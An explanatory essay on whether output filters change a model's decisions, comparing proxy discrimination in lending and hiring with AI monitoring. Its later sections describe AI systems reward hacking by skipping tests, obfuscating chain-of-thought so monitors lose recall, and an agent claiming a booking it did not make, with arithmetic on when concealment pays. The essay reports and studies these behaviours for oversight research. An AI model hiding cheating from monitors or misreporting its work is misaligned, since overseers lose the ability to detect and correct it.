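# Does Filtering a Model's Visible Outputs Change the Decisions Behind Them?

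## What is filtered, what is decided, and how to tell them apart

Output filtering means screening what an AI system writes before it reaches a reader, and blocking or rewriting whatever breaks a rule. Companies filter chatbot output for slurs and weapons instructions, and a firm that uses a model to make decisions about people can filter the explanations it sends with those decisions. In outcome auditing, an auditor ignores the wording and checks results, such as who got the loan or what the software did to the files. The same system can pass a filter and fail an audit, because filtering can remove a suspect sentence without changing the decision behind it. Economists and computer scientists have studied when that happens, and when suppressing the words changes the decision too.

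### A bank that checks its letters

A bank might use a large language model to screen loan applications. Each application lists the applicant's name, address, income, existing debts and repayment history, and the model returns "approve" or "reject" with a short explanation. Suppose the model rejects some Black applicants whom it would approve if their names and addresses were typical of white applicants and the rest of the file were the same. The bank is worried about this, so it installs a second program that reads every explanation and holds back any that mentions race or ethnicity.

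Two hypothetical applicants with identical finances receive letters from a bank. One is refused, and the letter cites debts of 40 per cent of income as too heavy for a loan of this size. The other is approved, and the letter cites the same 40 per cent but adds that a clean repayment record outweighs it. Neither letter contains a racial word, so both pass the filter. Every other letter the bank sends can pass too, without any change in who is approved. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar real pair from a model acting as loan officer. The two applications differ by one sentence about religious affiliation, and the model's explanations treat the same debt-to-income ratio in opposite ways without citing religion.

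*§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a regulation of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, or at least notice of the right to ask for them. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". They need not explain how a factor counted, so a rejection letter may list "length of residence" without further explanation. The bank's search for racial words checks only the letter's vocabulary, not whether the stated reasons are accurate.

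A *decision policy* is the rule, written or learned, by which a system turns inputs into decisions or actions. *Visible output* is whatever answers, explanations and reasoning a user or overseer can read. The bank's second program is an *output filter*, which blocks, edits or rewrites flagged text after the model has produced it, without changing the model. If the model answers application *x* with a decision *d* and an explanation *e*, the filter replaces *e* with a cleaner *e′*, and the bank sends out *d* with *e′*. By construction, the filter leaves the decision unchanged for every *x*.

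That holds only if the filter does not change *d*. Some systems discard the whole response when they find a flagged phrase and ask the model again, and a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the model rejects a borderline application in 60 runs out of 100, and that half of those rejections contain a flagged phrase but none of the approvals do. Discarding the flagged runs leaves 30 rejections and 40 approvals, so the chance that the bank's system rejects the application falls from 60 per cent to about 43, even though the model is unchanged.

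A lender could also create the mismatch on purpose. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and defined it as promoting a false perception that a model respects ethical values. The paper's procedure leaves an unfair model in place and searches for a short list of if-then rules that reproduces most of its decisions while looking fairer. A company could show an auditor the list and keep using the model. The bank with the word search may end up with presentable explanations for an unfair policy without intending to.

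### Where suppression can act

The bank could have intervened earlier by deleting information from the application before the model receives it. But a permitted feature, such as a postcode, can be a *proxy* that carries information about a forbidden one, such as race. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes a bank whose system learns from twenty years of loan records with no field for skin colour. The system learns to associate one postcode with defaults. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing credit there harms people of that origin. Researchers use the term "redundant encodings" for cases where other data already reveal who belongs to the group. Deleting the postcode as well may remove information that bears legitimately on repayment.

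The effect of removing a field also depends on whether the bank does it before or after training. A model's *parameters* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. If the bank blanks the field in the inputs to a trained model, only the input changes and the parameters stay the same. If the bank removes the field from its records before training, the model can't learn from it, so training produces different parameters, perhaps ones that give more weight to the postcode.

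Filtering finished text comes at the opposite end of the process. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) describes the usual chatbot version, in which a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) screens the model's output and a refusal replaces anything labelled unsafe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes external safeguards like this from those "baked into the model parameters". *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that someone who trains a model further can remove the safeguards inside it, while controls on the surrounding platform can persist.

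The remaining place to act is the training signal. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward can come from human raters, another AI model, or an automatic checker in subjects such as mathematics and coding (*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, 2026). Nobody writes down the resulting policy, and developers can only infer it from what the model does or from measurements of its internal workings.

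*Reward hacking* is earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, and models can learn to do it during training. For example, a coding model asked to make a set of tests pass might repair the program, or it might add a few lines that skip the tests. If the score depends only on whether any tests fail, both solutions get full marks.

Developers therefore add a *monitor*, a person or program that reads a model's text, actions or internal state and flags misbehaviour. A monitor can simply watch. It can also feed a *training penalty*, a lower reward given in training whenever a monitor flags something, and this does change the model itself. Write *R*(*y*) for the ordinary reward of a response *y*, and let *m*(*y*) be 1 if the monitor flags the response and 0 if it does not. With a penalty of size *c*, training now favours responses with a high value of

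*R*(*y*) − *c* · *m*(*y*).

A response can improve on this score by dropping the misbehaviour or by dropping only the words that set off the monitor. The second is a case of *obfuscation*, a change in text or internal state that stops a monitor from flagging behaviour that continues. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI applied such a penalty to a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

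A fall in the number of flags does not show which of these has happened, because it could reflect less misbehaviour or lower *recall*, the share of true cases of misbehaviour that a monitor flags. If 100 of 1,000 responses involve cheating, a monitor with 90 per cent recall flags 90 of them. After the model is trained with a penalty, the monitor might flag only 9 in 1,000. The model may now cheat in 10 responses, with recall unchanged, or it may still cheat in 100, with recall down to 9 per cent. Distinguishing the two requires a count of the cheating that does not depend on the monitor.

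An output filter can also guide training. Ball and Haupt start with a filter on finished text, then fine-tune the model (train it further) to steer its answers away from the borderline cases where the filter's classifier makes most of its mistakes. For reasoning that is unfit to show to users, OpenAI proposes that a separate model summarise or sanitise the chain of thought for display, while the original remains available to the monitor. This separate model only filters output, so it does not change the reasoning model's parameters.

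### When a policy counts as unchanged

Two policies are the same if they make the same decisions on the same inputs, even if their explanations differ. When a model's answers vary from run to run, the policies are the same if they make each decision with the same probability on each input, so a tester must run each input several times.

Comparing totals can miss changes in individual decisions. A bank may approve 700 of 1,000 applicants both before and after an intervention, but not the same 700. A high rate of agreement can also hide a large change for a small group. Aïvodji and colleagues score their rule lists by the share of cases on which list and model agree, and the same measure can compare an old policy with a new one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and the only change under the new policy is that it rejects 20 of them whom the old one approved. The policies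 agree on 98 per cent of cases, but the minority's approval rate falls by 20 percentage points.

Applied to the bank, this test allows three results when somebody suppresses a signal.

- **Decisions unchanged.** The filter on the letters has this result, as long as it touches only the letters.
- **Decisions changed only on the cases tested.** Say the bank penalises the model in training whenever two applications that differ only in the applicant's name get different answers. Afterwards the name makes no difference in such pairs, but an applicant who mentions a historically Black college still meets the old policy.
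- **Decisions changed throughout.** Names, colleges and postcodes stop standing in for race, including in kinds of application that nobody used in training or testing.

A tester who reuses the training pairs will see a perfect score whether the change is narrow or thorough. New cases help, preferably ones that signal race in a way the developers did not anticipate. Even then, no finite number of agreements proves that two policies are the same everywhere, though a single disagreement beyond chance variation proves that they differ. A thorough change also need not be an improvement, since the model could become equally harsh to everyone.

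Even a model that decides differently throughout may still hold the old information internally. As a neural network processes an application, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read a property such as deception, or in this case the applicant's likely race, from those numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with *activation steering*, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations and see whether the output changes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examines both outputs and internals for mortgage decisions. Its output test gives a model applications with the same credit risk and either a typically White or a typically Black name. It records the margin of each decision as well as the decision itself, since a model can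 lean further towards rejection without changing its decision. The internal part matters because later training or an unusual input might bring dormant information back into use.

### What a filter observes and what an audit observes

An output filter works on one text at a time, usually before delivery. It needs no data on a loan applicant's race or on what happened to anyone else. That is enough to prevent some harms. If a user asks for a nerve agent recipe and the filter blocks the answer, the recipe doesn't reach the user. But it isn't enough to prevent an unfair loan rejection, because the unfairness lies in a comparison with another applicant, real or hypothetical, whose file the filter never reads.

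An *outcome audit* is a test of who gets what, or of what was actually done, regardless of how the system describes it. One form is the *paired test*, which submits two cases that differin one feature, such as a name, and compares the decisions. The feature can also be dialect, with the same content written once in African American English and once in standard American English.

Arcuschin and colleagues automate the paired test. Their software writes two versions of each application, one with more of some feature and one with less. A language model decides on both, and they count the flips, or pairs in which the decisions differ. If the feature has no influence, approvals of only the version with more of it should be about as common as approvals of only the version with less. McNemar's test, a standard statistical test, checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. Flips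 that cancel out therefore don't count as a bias, even though each one changes the decision on an application.

They also check the explanations, using a much stricter test than the bank's word search. Another model checks whether the explanations in the flipped pairs cite the feature as a reason. Dismissing the feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but just repeating a detail from the application does not. If a feature shifts decisions but is cited in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped pairs, they report an "unverbalized bias". By bias they mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they leave open whether a particular shift is unfair.

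Auditors can also use records of real decisions instead of invented applicants. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending (2025)* uses 125,345 applications that a financial technology platform received between 2021 and 2023 for three-year loans. The data include each application's approval status, the amount and interest rate offered, and the lender's own risk variables, plus monthly repayments for funded loans. The auditors use estimated probabilities of each applicant's race and gender. Because only people who got a loan have repayment records, the auditors cannot directly observe whether the others would have repaid.

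The legal standing of such evidence has changed in the United States. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* includes notice of a final rule of April 22, 2026 that removed the "effects test" from the bureau's equal-credit regulation. The rule also states that the statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group. An audit can still measure unequal results, but under this rule those results alone do not make a lender liable.

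AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with software tools. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. For example, an agent may finish by saying that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An auditor has to query the database to find out.

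## What theory predicts when a visible signal is removed

Years before developers trained language models against monitors, lawyers and computer scientists had worked out what happens when a decision-maker can no longer see a forbidden attribute. Their main conclusion is that hiding the attribute achieves little if the remaining data reveal it. People who work on monitors predict that a model punished for flagged text may stop producing the text but keep misbehaving. The two predictions sound similar, but they involve different mechanisms and hold under different conditions.

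### Deleting an input

Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; published in the California Law Review in 2016) that a program trained on past decisions can inherit the prejudices of the people who made them. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a program that a British medical school built in the 1980s to sort applications and trained on earlier admission files. It discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had.

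Even accurate records can lead a model to use a predictor that correlates with race. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would soon quit. One of the best predictors was how far an employee lived from work. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also correlate with race, and Evolv dropped it. Barocas and Selbst describe such models as "too good" because they correctly pick up a trait that is unevenly distributed in society. They saw no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation must be before it should worry an employer.

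In computer science, *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) called the strategy of ignoring protected attributes "fairness through blindness" and listed the ways it fails. One is redundant encoding, where other data reveal group membership. For example, if a gay man's Facebook profile no longer lists his sex or whether he is interested in men or women, his sexuality is almost surely not hidden, because his male friends' preferences help to predict his own. Redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

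A small calculation shows roughly how much of a gap survives. Suppose a bank's past applicants came from two groups of equal size, and its loan officers approved 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. The town has two postcodes, with 90 per cent of group A living in the northern one and 90 per cent of group B in the southern one. The bank deletes the group field and trains a model that sees only the postcode and approves people in each postcode at the same rate the officers did.

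Nine in ten northern applicants belong to group A, so the officers approved 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 per cent of applicants there. In the south they approved 42 per cent. The model therefore approves 0.9 × 58 + 0.1 × 42 = 56.4 per cent of group A and, by the same calculation, 43.6 per cent of group B. The gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 12.8.

More generally, let *q* be the postcode's accuracy, meaning the share of each group that lives in its own postcode. Each postcode mixes the two groups, so the approval rates of the postcodes differ by only (2*q* − 1) times the original gap. Each group is also spread over both postcodes, which shrinks the difference by the same factor again:

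new gap = (2*q* − 1)² × old gap.

The better the postcode predicts group, the more of the gap remains. If *q* is 0.5, the postcode gives no information about group and the gap disappears. A quarter of the gap remains when *q* is 0.75, almost two-thirds at 0.9, and about 96 per cent at 0.99.

The formula depends on strong assumptions about the sizes of the groups and how the officers made decisions. If group B makes up only a tenth of applicants, the same pattern of residence leaves a gap of 7.8 points, because half the applicants in the southern postcode belong to group A. The formula also assumes that the officers' approvals depended on group alone. If the officers also weighed income, and income differs between the postcodes, the model will learn that effect too, and the gap could be larger or smaller.

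The example also assumes that the model copies the officers' rates, but many real systems apply a cut-off instead. A model that approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above 50 per cent would approve everyone in the north and nobody in the south. It would accept 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, a gap four times as large as the one the officers produced.

Real lenders have more data than a postcode. If the model has three features, each 90 per cent accurate and with errors that are independent within each group, the gap returns to about 18 of the original 20 points. This is the usual argument for why blindness fails with large datasets, but it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the three features contain the same information in different forms, the gap stays at 12.8 points.

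Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the argument on the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had reported their race. They trained a model to predict race from names and home areas alone, then added age, insurance, vital signs, diagnoses and procedures in stages. The full set had 1,232 features, over 1,000 of them medical. The added information improved the model's score only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.944 when every patient counted equally and from 0.585 to 0.621 when every racial group did, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's predictions remained uncertain, especially for small groups.

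That is good evidence against the idea that a big enough dataset always reveals race. It is weaker evidence that blindness works, because names and addresses already predicted race well and a bank has both. Cheng and colleagues also cite a study of Boston mortgage applications in which the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than postcodes did. In another study they cite, models could often tell Black patients from white ones using clinical notes, while more than 40 physicians reading the same notes could not. How well a dataset predicts race seems to depend more on which features it contains than on how many.

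### When a feature counts as a proxy

Most useful features correlate with race or sex to some degree, so a law against proxies needs a definition that doesn't ban everything. In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) set two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm a protected group, and it must be useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it does so.

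Their example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to testing for BRCA variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It probably isn't a proxy for race, even if African Americans pay more as a result, because it would predict claims equally well among applicants of the same race. The example suggests testing for a proxy by adding the protected trait to the model and seeing whether the suspect feature still predicts anything. In the town with two postcodes it would not, because the officers looked only at group.

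Prince and Schwarcz argue that how readily a model will use proxies depends on why the protected trait is predictive. The gene for Huntington's disease, for example, causes the disease, and no neutral data can replace that information. A model without the genetic test result will use any data that partly reveals it, such as family history or visits to a support group's website. Prince and Schwarcz call this causal proxy discrimination.

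Car insurance offers an example of "opaque proxy discrimination." Young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and insurers have had no good way to measure care, so a model barred from using sex will use stand-ins for it. Those stand-ins may stop being useful once devices in cars record how often a driver brakes suddenly. Indirect proxy discrimination is easier to fix. If a job requires height but the applications don't record it, a model might infer sex from Netflix viewing habits because men are taller on average. Recording applicants' heights would make that inference unnecessary.

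Prince and Schwarcz consider proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" in the gene and driving examples, where no available neutral data capture what the trait predicts. They consider it only possible in the height example. More data can make it more or less likely there, because a larger dataset contains more proxies for sex but may also contain height itself.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses formal logic to define a proxy. The definition starts with background knowledge, a set of constraints that all real people satisfy. A feature is a proxy for a protected feature if, in some context that mentions neither, learning the first lets you deduce the second when you couldn't before. In the German Credit dataset, the paper's case study, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so among single applicants,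 borrowing to buy a car implies being male. One applicant, Yahya, gets a good credit rating, and the explanation lists a minimal set of features that guarantees it. The list doesn't include gender, but every real applicant with those features is a man.

They also prove a limit of testing for bias by changing the protected feature and checking whether the decision changes. Whenever a proxy for that feature exists, it is possible to build two decision rules that agree on every real person even though one passes this test and the other fails. For example, one rule might approve all single car buyers, and another only those who are men. Both approve the same people in this dataset because it contains no single women buying cars. Changing a single man's recorded gender to female would change only the second rule's decision, so only that rule would fail the test.

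Logical certainty is a demanding standard. A tenth of applicants from the northern postcode belong to group B, so a resident's group cannot be deduced from the postcode. The postcode would therefore not count as a proxy under this definition, even though it preserves most of the gap.

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, measures how strongly a feature acts as a proxy. The test finds the value, or range of values, of the feature at which the share of group members is highest. That share is 90 per cent for the postcode, so a cut-off of 95 per cent would miss it. Sharma uses 95 per cent only to illustrate what is wrong with fixed cut-offs. If a group makes up half the population, a feature reaches 95 per cent when some value of it is 19 times as common among members as among others. If the group makes up 3 per cent, the value has to be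 about 614 times as common, so a fixed cut-off makes proxies for rare groups much harder to catch.

Sharma would instead let each lender choose a limit for this ratio and apply the same limit to every group. The postcode's ratio is 9. A lender that sets the limit at 10 would keep the postcode and each of the three independent features that together restore 18 points of the gap, because the test examines one feature at a time.

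Dwork and colleagues avoid having to identify proxies at all. They require that people who are similar for the purpose at hand get similar treatment:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *M*(*x*) gives applicant *x*'s chances of each outcome, *D* measures how far apart two sets of chances are, and *d* is a number from 0 to 1 for how different two applicants are as borrowers. For a yes-or-no loan decision, the condition requires that the two applicants' chances of approval differ by no more than *d*. If they have the same finances and address is irrelevant to *d*, then *d* is zero. A bank that gives one of them a 58 per cent chance of approval and the other 42 per cent breaks the condition, whichever feature caused the difference.

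An auditor can use the same condition to detect unfairness, even if *d* draws on data that the model never received. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose *d*, but they admit that justifying it is among the most challenging parts of their framework.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the resulting legal bind. A decision-maker must ignore a protected attribute to avoid treating people differently because of it, but must consider it to avoid unequal results. Cofone proposes altering the training data instead of blocking the attribute.

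### Filtering finished text

An output filter does not cause this kind of substitution, because it acts only after the model has responded. It conditions the model's distribution of responses on "not flagged", so readers get the usual responses minus the ones the monitor flagged.

In an invented example, a coding model completes 1,000 runs and cheats in 300 of them. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the cheating runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, so it flags 285 cheating runs and 35 honest runs. Of the 680 runs that pass, 15 are cheats, or about 2 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the filter. That is a large benefit to whoever uses the code, but a filter that checks the text at the end of a run is too late if the run has already deleted somebody's files.

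Now suppose the developers train the model with a penalty for flagged runs. Cheating halves to 150 runs in 1,000, but the monitor's recall drops to 5 per cent. (OpenAI's researchers measured a steep fall in recall when they penalised flagged reasoning.) The monitor catches seven or eight cheats and misses roughly 142. It also wrongly flags 42 or 43 honest runs, making about 50 flags in all.

| Per 1,000 runs | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
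|---|---|---|
| Cheats | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged runs | 320 | 50 |
| Cheats that pass the filter | 15 | about 142 |
| Cheats as a share of runs that pass | 2% | 15% |

The monitor is now useless, because cheats make up 15 per cent of both the runs it flags and the runs it doesn't. But developers who looked only at the flags and assumed that recall was still 95 per cent would calculate that cheating had stopped completely, because a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate flags 50 runs in 1,000 even when every run is honest.

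Whether the training helped depends on whether people rely on a filter when they use the model. Those who run it without one now see half as many cheats as before, while those who rely on the filter see more than nine times as many.

### Penalising flagged text in training

Nothing in the arithmetic explains why recall should fall. The reason people expect it to comes from the reward. Let *g* be the extra reward that cheating earns over honest work, *c* the size of the penalty, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. On average, a cheating run then scores better than an honest one by

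*g* − *c*(*r* − *f*).

If *g* is 1, *c* is 2, and the monitor has its original recall of 95 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the advantage of cheating is −0.8, so cheating is worse than not cheating. If recall drops to 5 per cent, the advantage rises to 1, the same as it would be without a penalty. The advantage is zero when recall is 55 per cent.

A higher average score can come from less cheating or from the monitor catching a smaller share of it, and the training software does not distinguish between the two. The model learns whichever change is easier to reach and better rewarded, even if it has no representation of the monitor.

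"Easier to reach" matters because training can only reinforce responses that the model produces. In a hypothetical programming task, a run can be an honest attempt, an open cheat that the monitor flags 95 per cent of the time, or a silent cheat that it flags 5 per cent of the time. Passing the tests adds 1 to the score and a flag subtracts 1. Cheats always pass. On hard tasks, honest attempts pass only 20 per cent of the time and average 0.15 after false alarms. Open cheats average 0.05 and silent cheats 0.95.

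Training pushes the model towards honest work, though only slightly, if it never produces a silent cheat. But even a few silent cheats are likely to spread, because they score so much better than anything else. On easier tasks, where honest attempts pass 90 per cent of the time, honest work scores 0.85 on average. Silent cheats still score higher, but by 0.10 instead of 0.80, so the pressure towards them is an eighth as strong.

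Behaviour is more likely to improve when honest attempts earn nearly as much reward as cheating and when the monitor checks something the cheat requires. For example, a monitor that checks whether the tests were edited is hard to evade by rewording. Improvement is also more likely if the model can't cheat without writing out a plan, since removing the plan may then remove the cheat. Obfuscation is more likely than improvement when honest attempts usually fail, when the monitor reacts to particular phrases, or when the model can cheat without mentioning it.

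The argument doesn't determine which will happen in a given case. The reward formula contains no term for how often silent cheats turn up early in training, and that frequency can't be inferred from the monitor's design. The formula also leaves out generalisation. Open and silent cheating may depend on many of the same internal mechanisms, in which case penalising open cheating could suppress both. Or the penalty might affect only the part of the model that produces the incriminating sentences. Only experiments can show which of these happens.

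### How far the analogy goes

Filtering a model's finished text removes evidence, but without further training, nothing makes the model replace it with another signal. These arguments therefore don't support a general rule that suppressed information always gets through in another form.

Deleting an input is a better comparison for a training penalty, because in both cases several signals can carry the same information, and suppressing one may leave the others in place. Both problems also have remedies that remove the benefit of the unwanted behaviour. Once an employer records height, inferring sex no longer improves a model's predictions, and once a test suite can't be skipped, a coding model gains nothing by trying. In both cases, checking whether the suppression worked requires information that the suppressed signal no longer supplies. Prince and Schwarcz suggest allowing, or even requiring,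 firms to collect data on protected characteristics so that someone can test for proxies. Similarly, a developer who penalises flagged text needs a separate count of the cheating.

However, a training penalty rewards concealment, while deleting race from a bank's records does not. A lending model learns to use postcodes because they help it predict the bank's past decisions or its losses, and it would do so whether or not anyone was looking for proxies. Under a training penalty, a cheat that escapes the monitor scores better than the same cheat described openly, so obfuscation could develop in a model that had never hidden anything.

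The order of events also differs. An applicant's race comes before the loan decision and affects it through a proxy. A rejection letter is written after the decision, so deleting a word from the letter doesn't change the decision. A chain of thought falls between these cases because the model may rely on it when answering. To the extent that it does, suppressing the reasoning is more like deleting an input.

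Obfuscation also has no equivalent of (2*q* − 1)². The data limit how much of the gap a proxy can restore, and Cheng and colleagues could measure how much their health records revealed about race. A language model composes its own output, so there is no fixed dataset for calculating how well it could hide a cheat.

Training that pushes directly for equal outcomes is probably the closest parallel in the fairness literature to a penalty on cheating. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* discusses methods that use the sensitive attribute during training but produce a classifier that doesn't use it when making decisions. Such a classifier can narrow the gap in outcomes between groups by giving less weight to features that correlate with group membership, or by using those features as proxies to favour the disadvantaged group. Either way, training has changed the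 decisions, which is also what a penalty on cheating is meant to do.

This kind of pressure can also fail to achieve its purpose. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who wants to reach people with HIV, under a rule that HIV-positive people must see the advertisement at the same rate as everyone else. If the advertiser cares most about those who have developed AIDS, its best strategy is to show them the advertisement and withhold it from other HIV-positive people. This satisfies the rule, and the advertiser still reaches the people it most wanted to target.

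## Field studies of decisions after a sensitive attribute was hidden

American job applications often ask people to tick a box if they have a criminal conviction. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, counts more than 150 cities and counties and 35 states with "ban the box" laws, which make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions. Supporters expected the laws to help Black men in particular, because a larger share of them have criminal records. But an employer who can't see whether an applicant has a record might guess, using race as a proxy.

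### Ban the box

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) studied the effect of ban-the-box laws in New Jersey and New York City. They sent employers about 15,000 online applications from invented young men, some before each law took effect in 2015 and the rest afterwards. The jobs were entry-level, mostly in chain shops and restaurants. They sent the applications in pairs, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name. About half of the applicants, chosen at random, had a felony conviction for a minor property or drug crime. Agan and Starr counted a callback whenever an employer left a phone message or sent an email asking the applicant to get in touch or come for an interview.

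Employers that asked about convictions called back 8.2 per cent of applicants with a record and 13.4 per cent of those without one. Race made little difference at these employers until the law removed the question. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from the research centre J-PAL, gives callback rates of 10.7 per cent for Black applicants and about 11.5 per cent for white applicants before the change. Afterwards the rates were 10.4 and 14.8 per cent. White applicants' relative lead grew from 7 per cent to 43 per cent.

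Stores whose forms had never had the box served as a comparison group, in case something else, such as the season, had changed between the two rounds. They received nearly two-thirds of the first-round applications. The racial gap at these stores did not grow, according to the working paper *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016). Relative to them, the gap at affected employers widened by 3.6 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The p-values were around 0.04, so the data are also compatible with a much smaller effect.

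The working paper's figures also suggest which applicants gained and which lost. After the law took effect, employers could not tell which applicants had records, so each race has a single callback rate. The last column subtracts the 1.3-point rise in callbacks at stores the law did not affect.

| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Change, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 points |
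| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 points |
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 points |
| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 points |

White men with criminal records gained the most, while Black men without records could no longer show that they had none. Agan and Starr call the adjustment back-of-the-envelope, and their sample was too small to test the four groups separately.

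The racial gap in callbacks grew by roughly fifteen times as much as it would have if employers had guessed accurately about criminal records. In the survey data that Agan and Starr use, 29.4 per cent of young Black men without college degrees had a conviction, compared with 24.7 per cent of similar white men. At these employers, a record lowered the chance of a callback by 5.2 percentage points. If employers had replaced each applicant's record with the average for his race, the gap would have grown by 4.7 per cent of 5.2 points, or about a quarter of a point.

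That calculation ignores cut-offs, which can magnify a small difference in estimated risk. The applications included a check on this, because a random half of the applicants had a GED, a certificate for people who did not finish high school, and the rest had an ordinary diploma. Among young men without college degrees, 43 per cent of GED holders had a conviction by age 25, against 18 per cent of those with diplomas. If employers were making good use of the remaining data, with or without a cut-off, their treatment of GED holders should have worsened more than their treatment of applicants with Black names, but their treatment of GED holders did not change significantly. Agan and Starr conclude that employers relied on exaggerated impressions of racial differences in conviction rates.

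A store manager who relies on a stereotype can give race more weight than any data would justify, so human substitution is harder to predict than the substitution in the town with two postcodes.

### From callbacks to jobs

Callbacks are only the first step in hiring, and studies of actual employment disagree. Rose linked earnings records to court records for roughly 300,000 people with convictions in Washington State, where Seattle banned the box for public and private employers in 2013. Convictions reduced earnings, which were $831 a quarter (about 30 per cent) lower three years after a first felony conviction than three years before it. But the Seattle law had a negligible effect on employment and pay. One of Rose's comparisons, between people released from prison to Seattle and people released elsewhere, could have detected a change in employment of less than one percentage point.

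Rose offers two explanations. Employers may have continued to run background checks before making a final offer, and rejected the same people at that stage. Or people with convictions may already have been applying mostly to firms willing to hire them. If the first explanation is right, the law hid the record only until the background check, so it could change who got an interview without changing who got the job.

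Public employers may behave differently. Craigie's *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (2020) used a national survey that followed the same people from 2005 to 2015 and found that ban-the-box policies raised the probability of public employment for people with convictions by about 30 per cent on average. The study found no evidence of racial stereotyping in public jobs, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's article *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective*. Craigie told the centre that the evidence is mixed once private employers are included.

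Two other studies of whole groups of workers reached opposite conclusions about Black men. By Rose's account, Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, found that the laws reduced employment among young Black and Hispanic men with little education. Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, found that employment rose by up to 4 per cent among residents of high-crime neighbourhoods, and that Black men gained on balance. They also found that employers raised their experience requirements, which is also a substitution, but one that uses a feature employers may lawfully consider.

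The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Half of Agan and Starr's invented applicants had records and all had racially distinctive names, which is not true of real applicants. Rose also points out that only 37 per cent of the stores had asked about records before the laws, and that average callback rates across all employers rose slightly for both races afterwards. There is good evidence that some private employers used race as a substitute for the missing record, but much weaker evidence that this reduced the number of Black men in work.

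### Anonymous CVs in France

J-PAL mentions hiding applicants' names as well as their records as a possible remedy, and notes that nobody has tested the combination in the United States. A French trial of anonymous CVs shows why the result is hard to predict. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a programme in which the public employment service removed identifying details from the CVs it sent to hiring firms. Participation was voluntary, and firms that agreed received either anonymous or ordinary CVs at random. Firms that received anonymous CVs were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates than firms that could see names.

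Part of the explanation is that firms volunteered for the scheme, and those that discriminated against minority candidates had little reason to join because it would make discrimination harder. If the volunteers were mostly firms that already treated these candidates well, or slightly favoured them, anonymity removed an advantage the candidates had. Random assignment makes the comparison among volunteers reliable, but it can't show what would have happened at the firms that declined. A law requiring every employer to use anonymous CVs might have had the opposite effect.

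Behaghel and colleagues also argue that recruiters judge the same weakness differently depending on the candidate. Suppose a recruiter scores CVs out of ten and normally takes off three points for a year without work. If the name suggests a minority candidate, the recruiter may suspect that discrimination caused the gap and take off only one point. If the name is hidden, the recruiter takes off all three. If minority candidates have more such gaps, anonymous CVs will lower their scores even though recruiters now apply the same rule to everyone.

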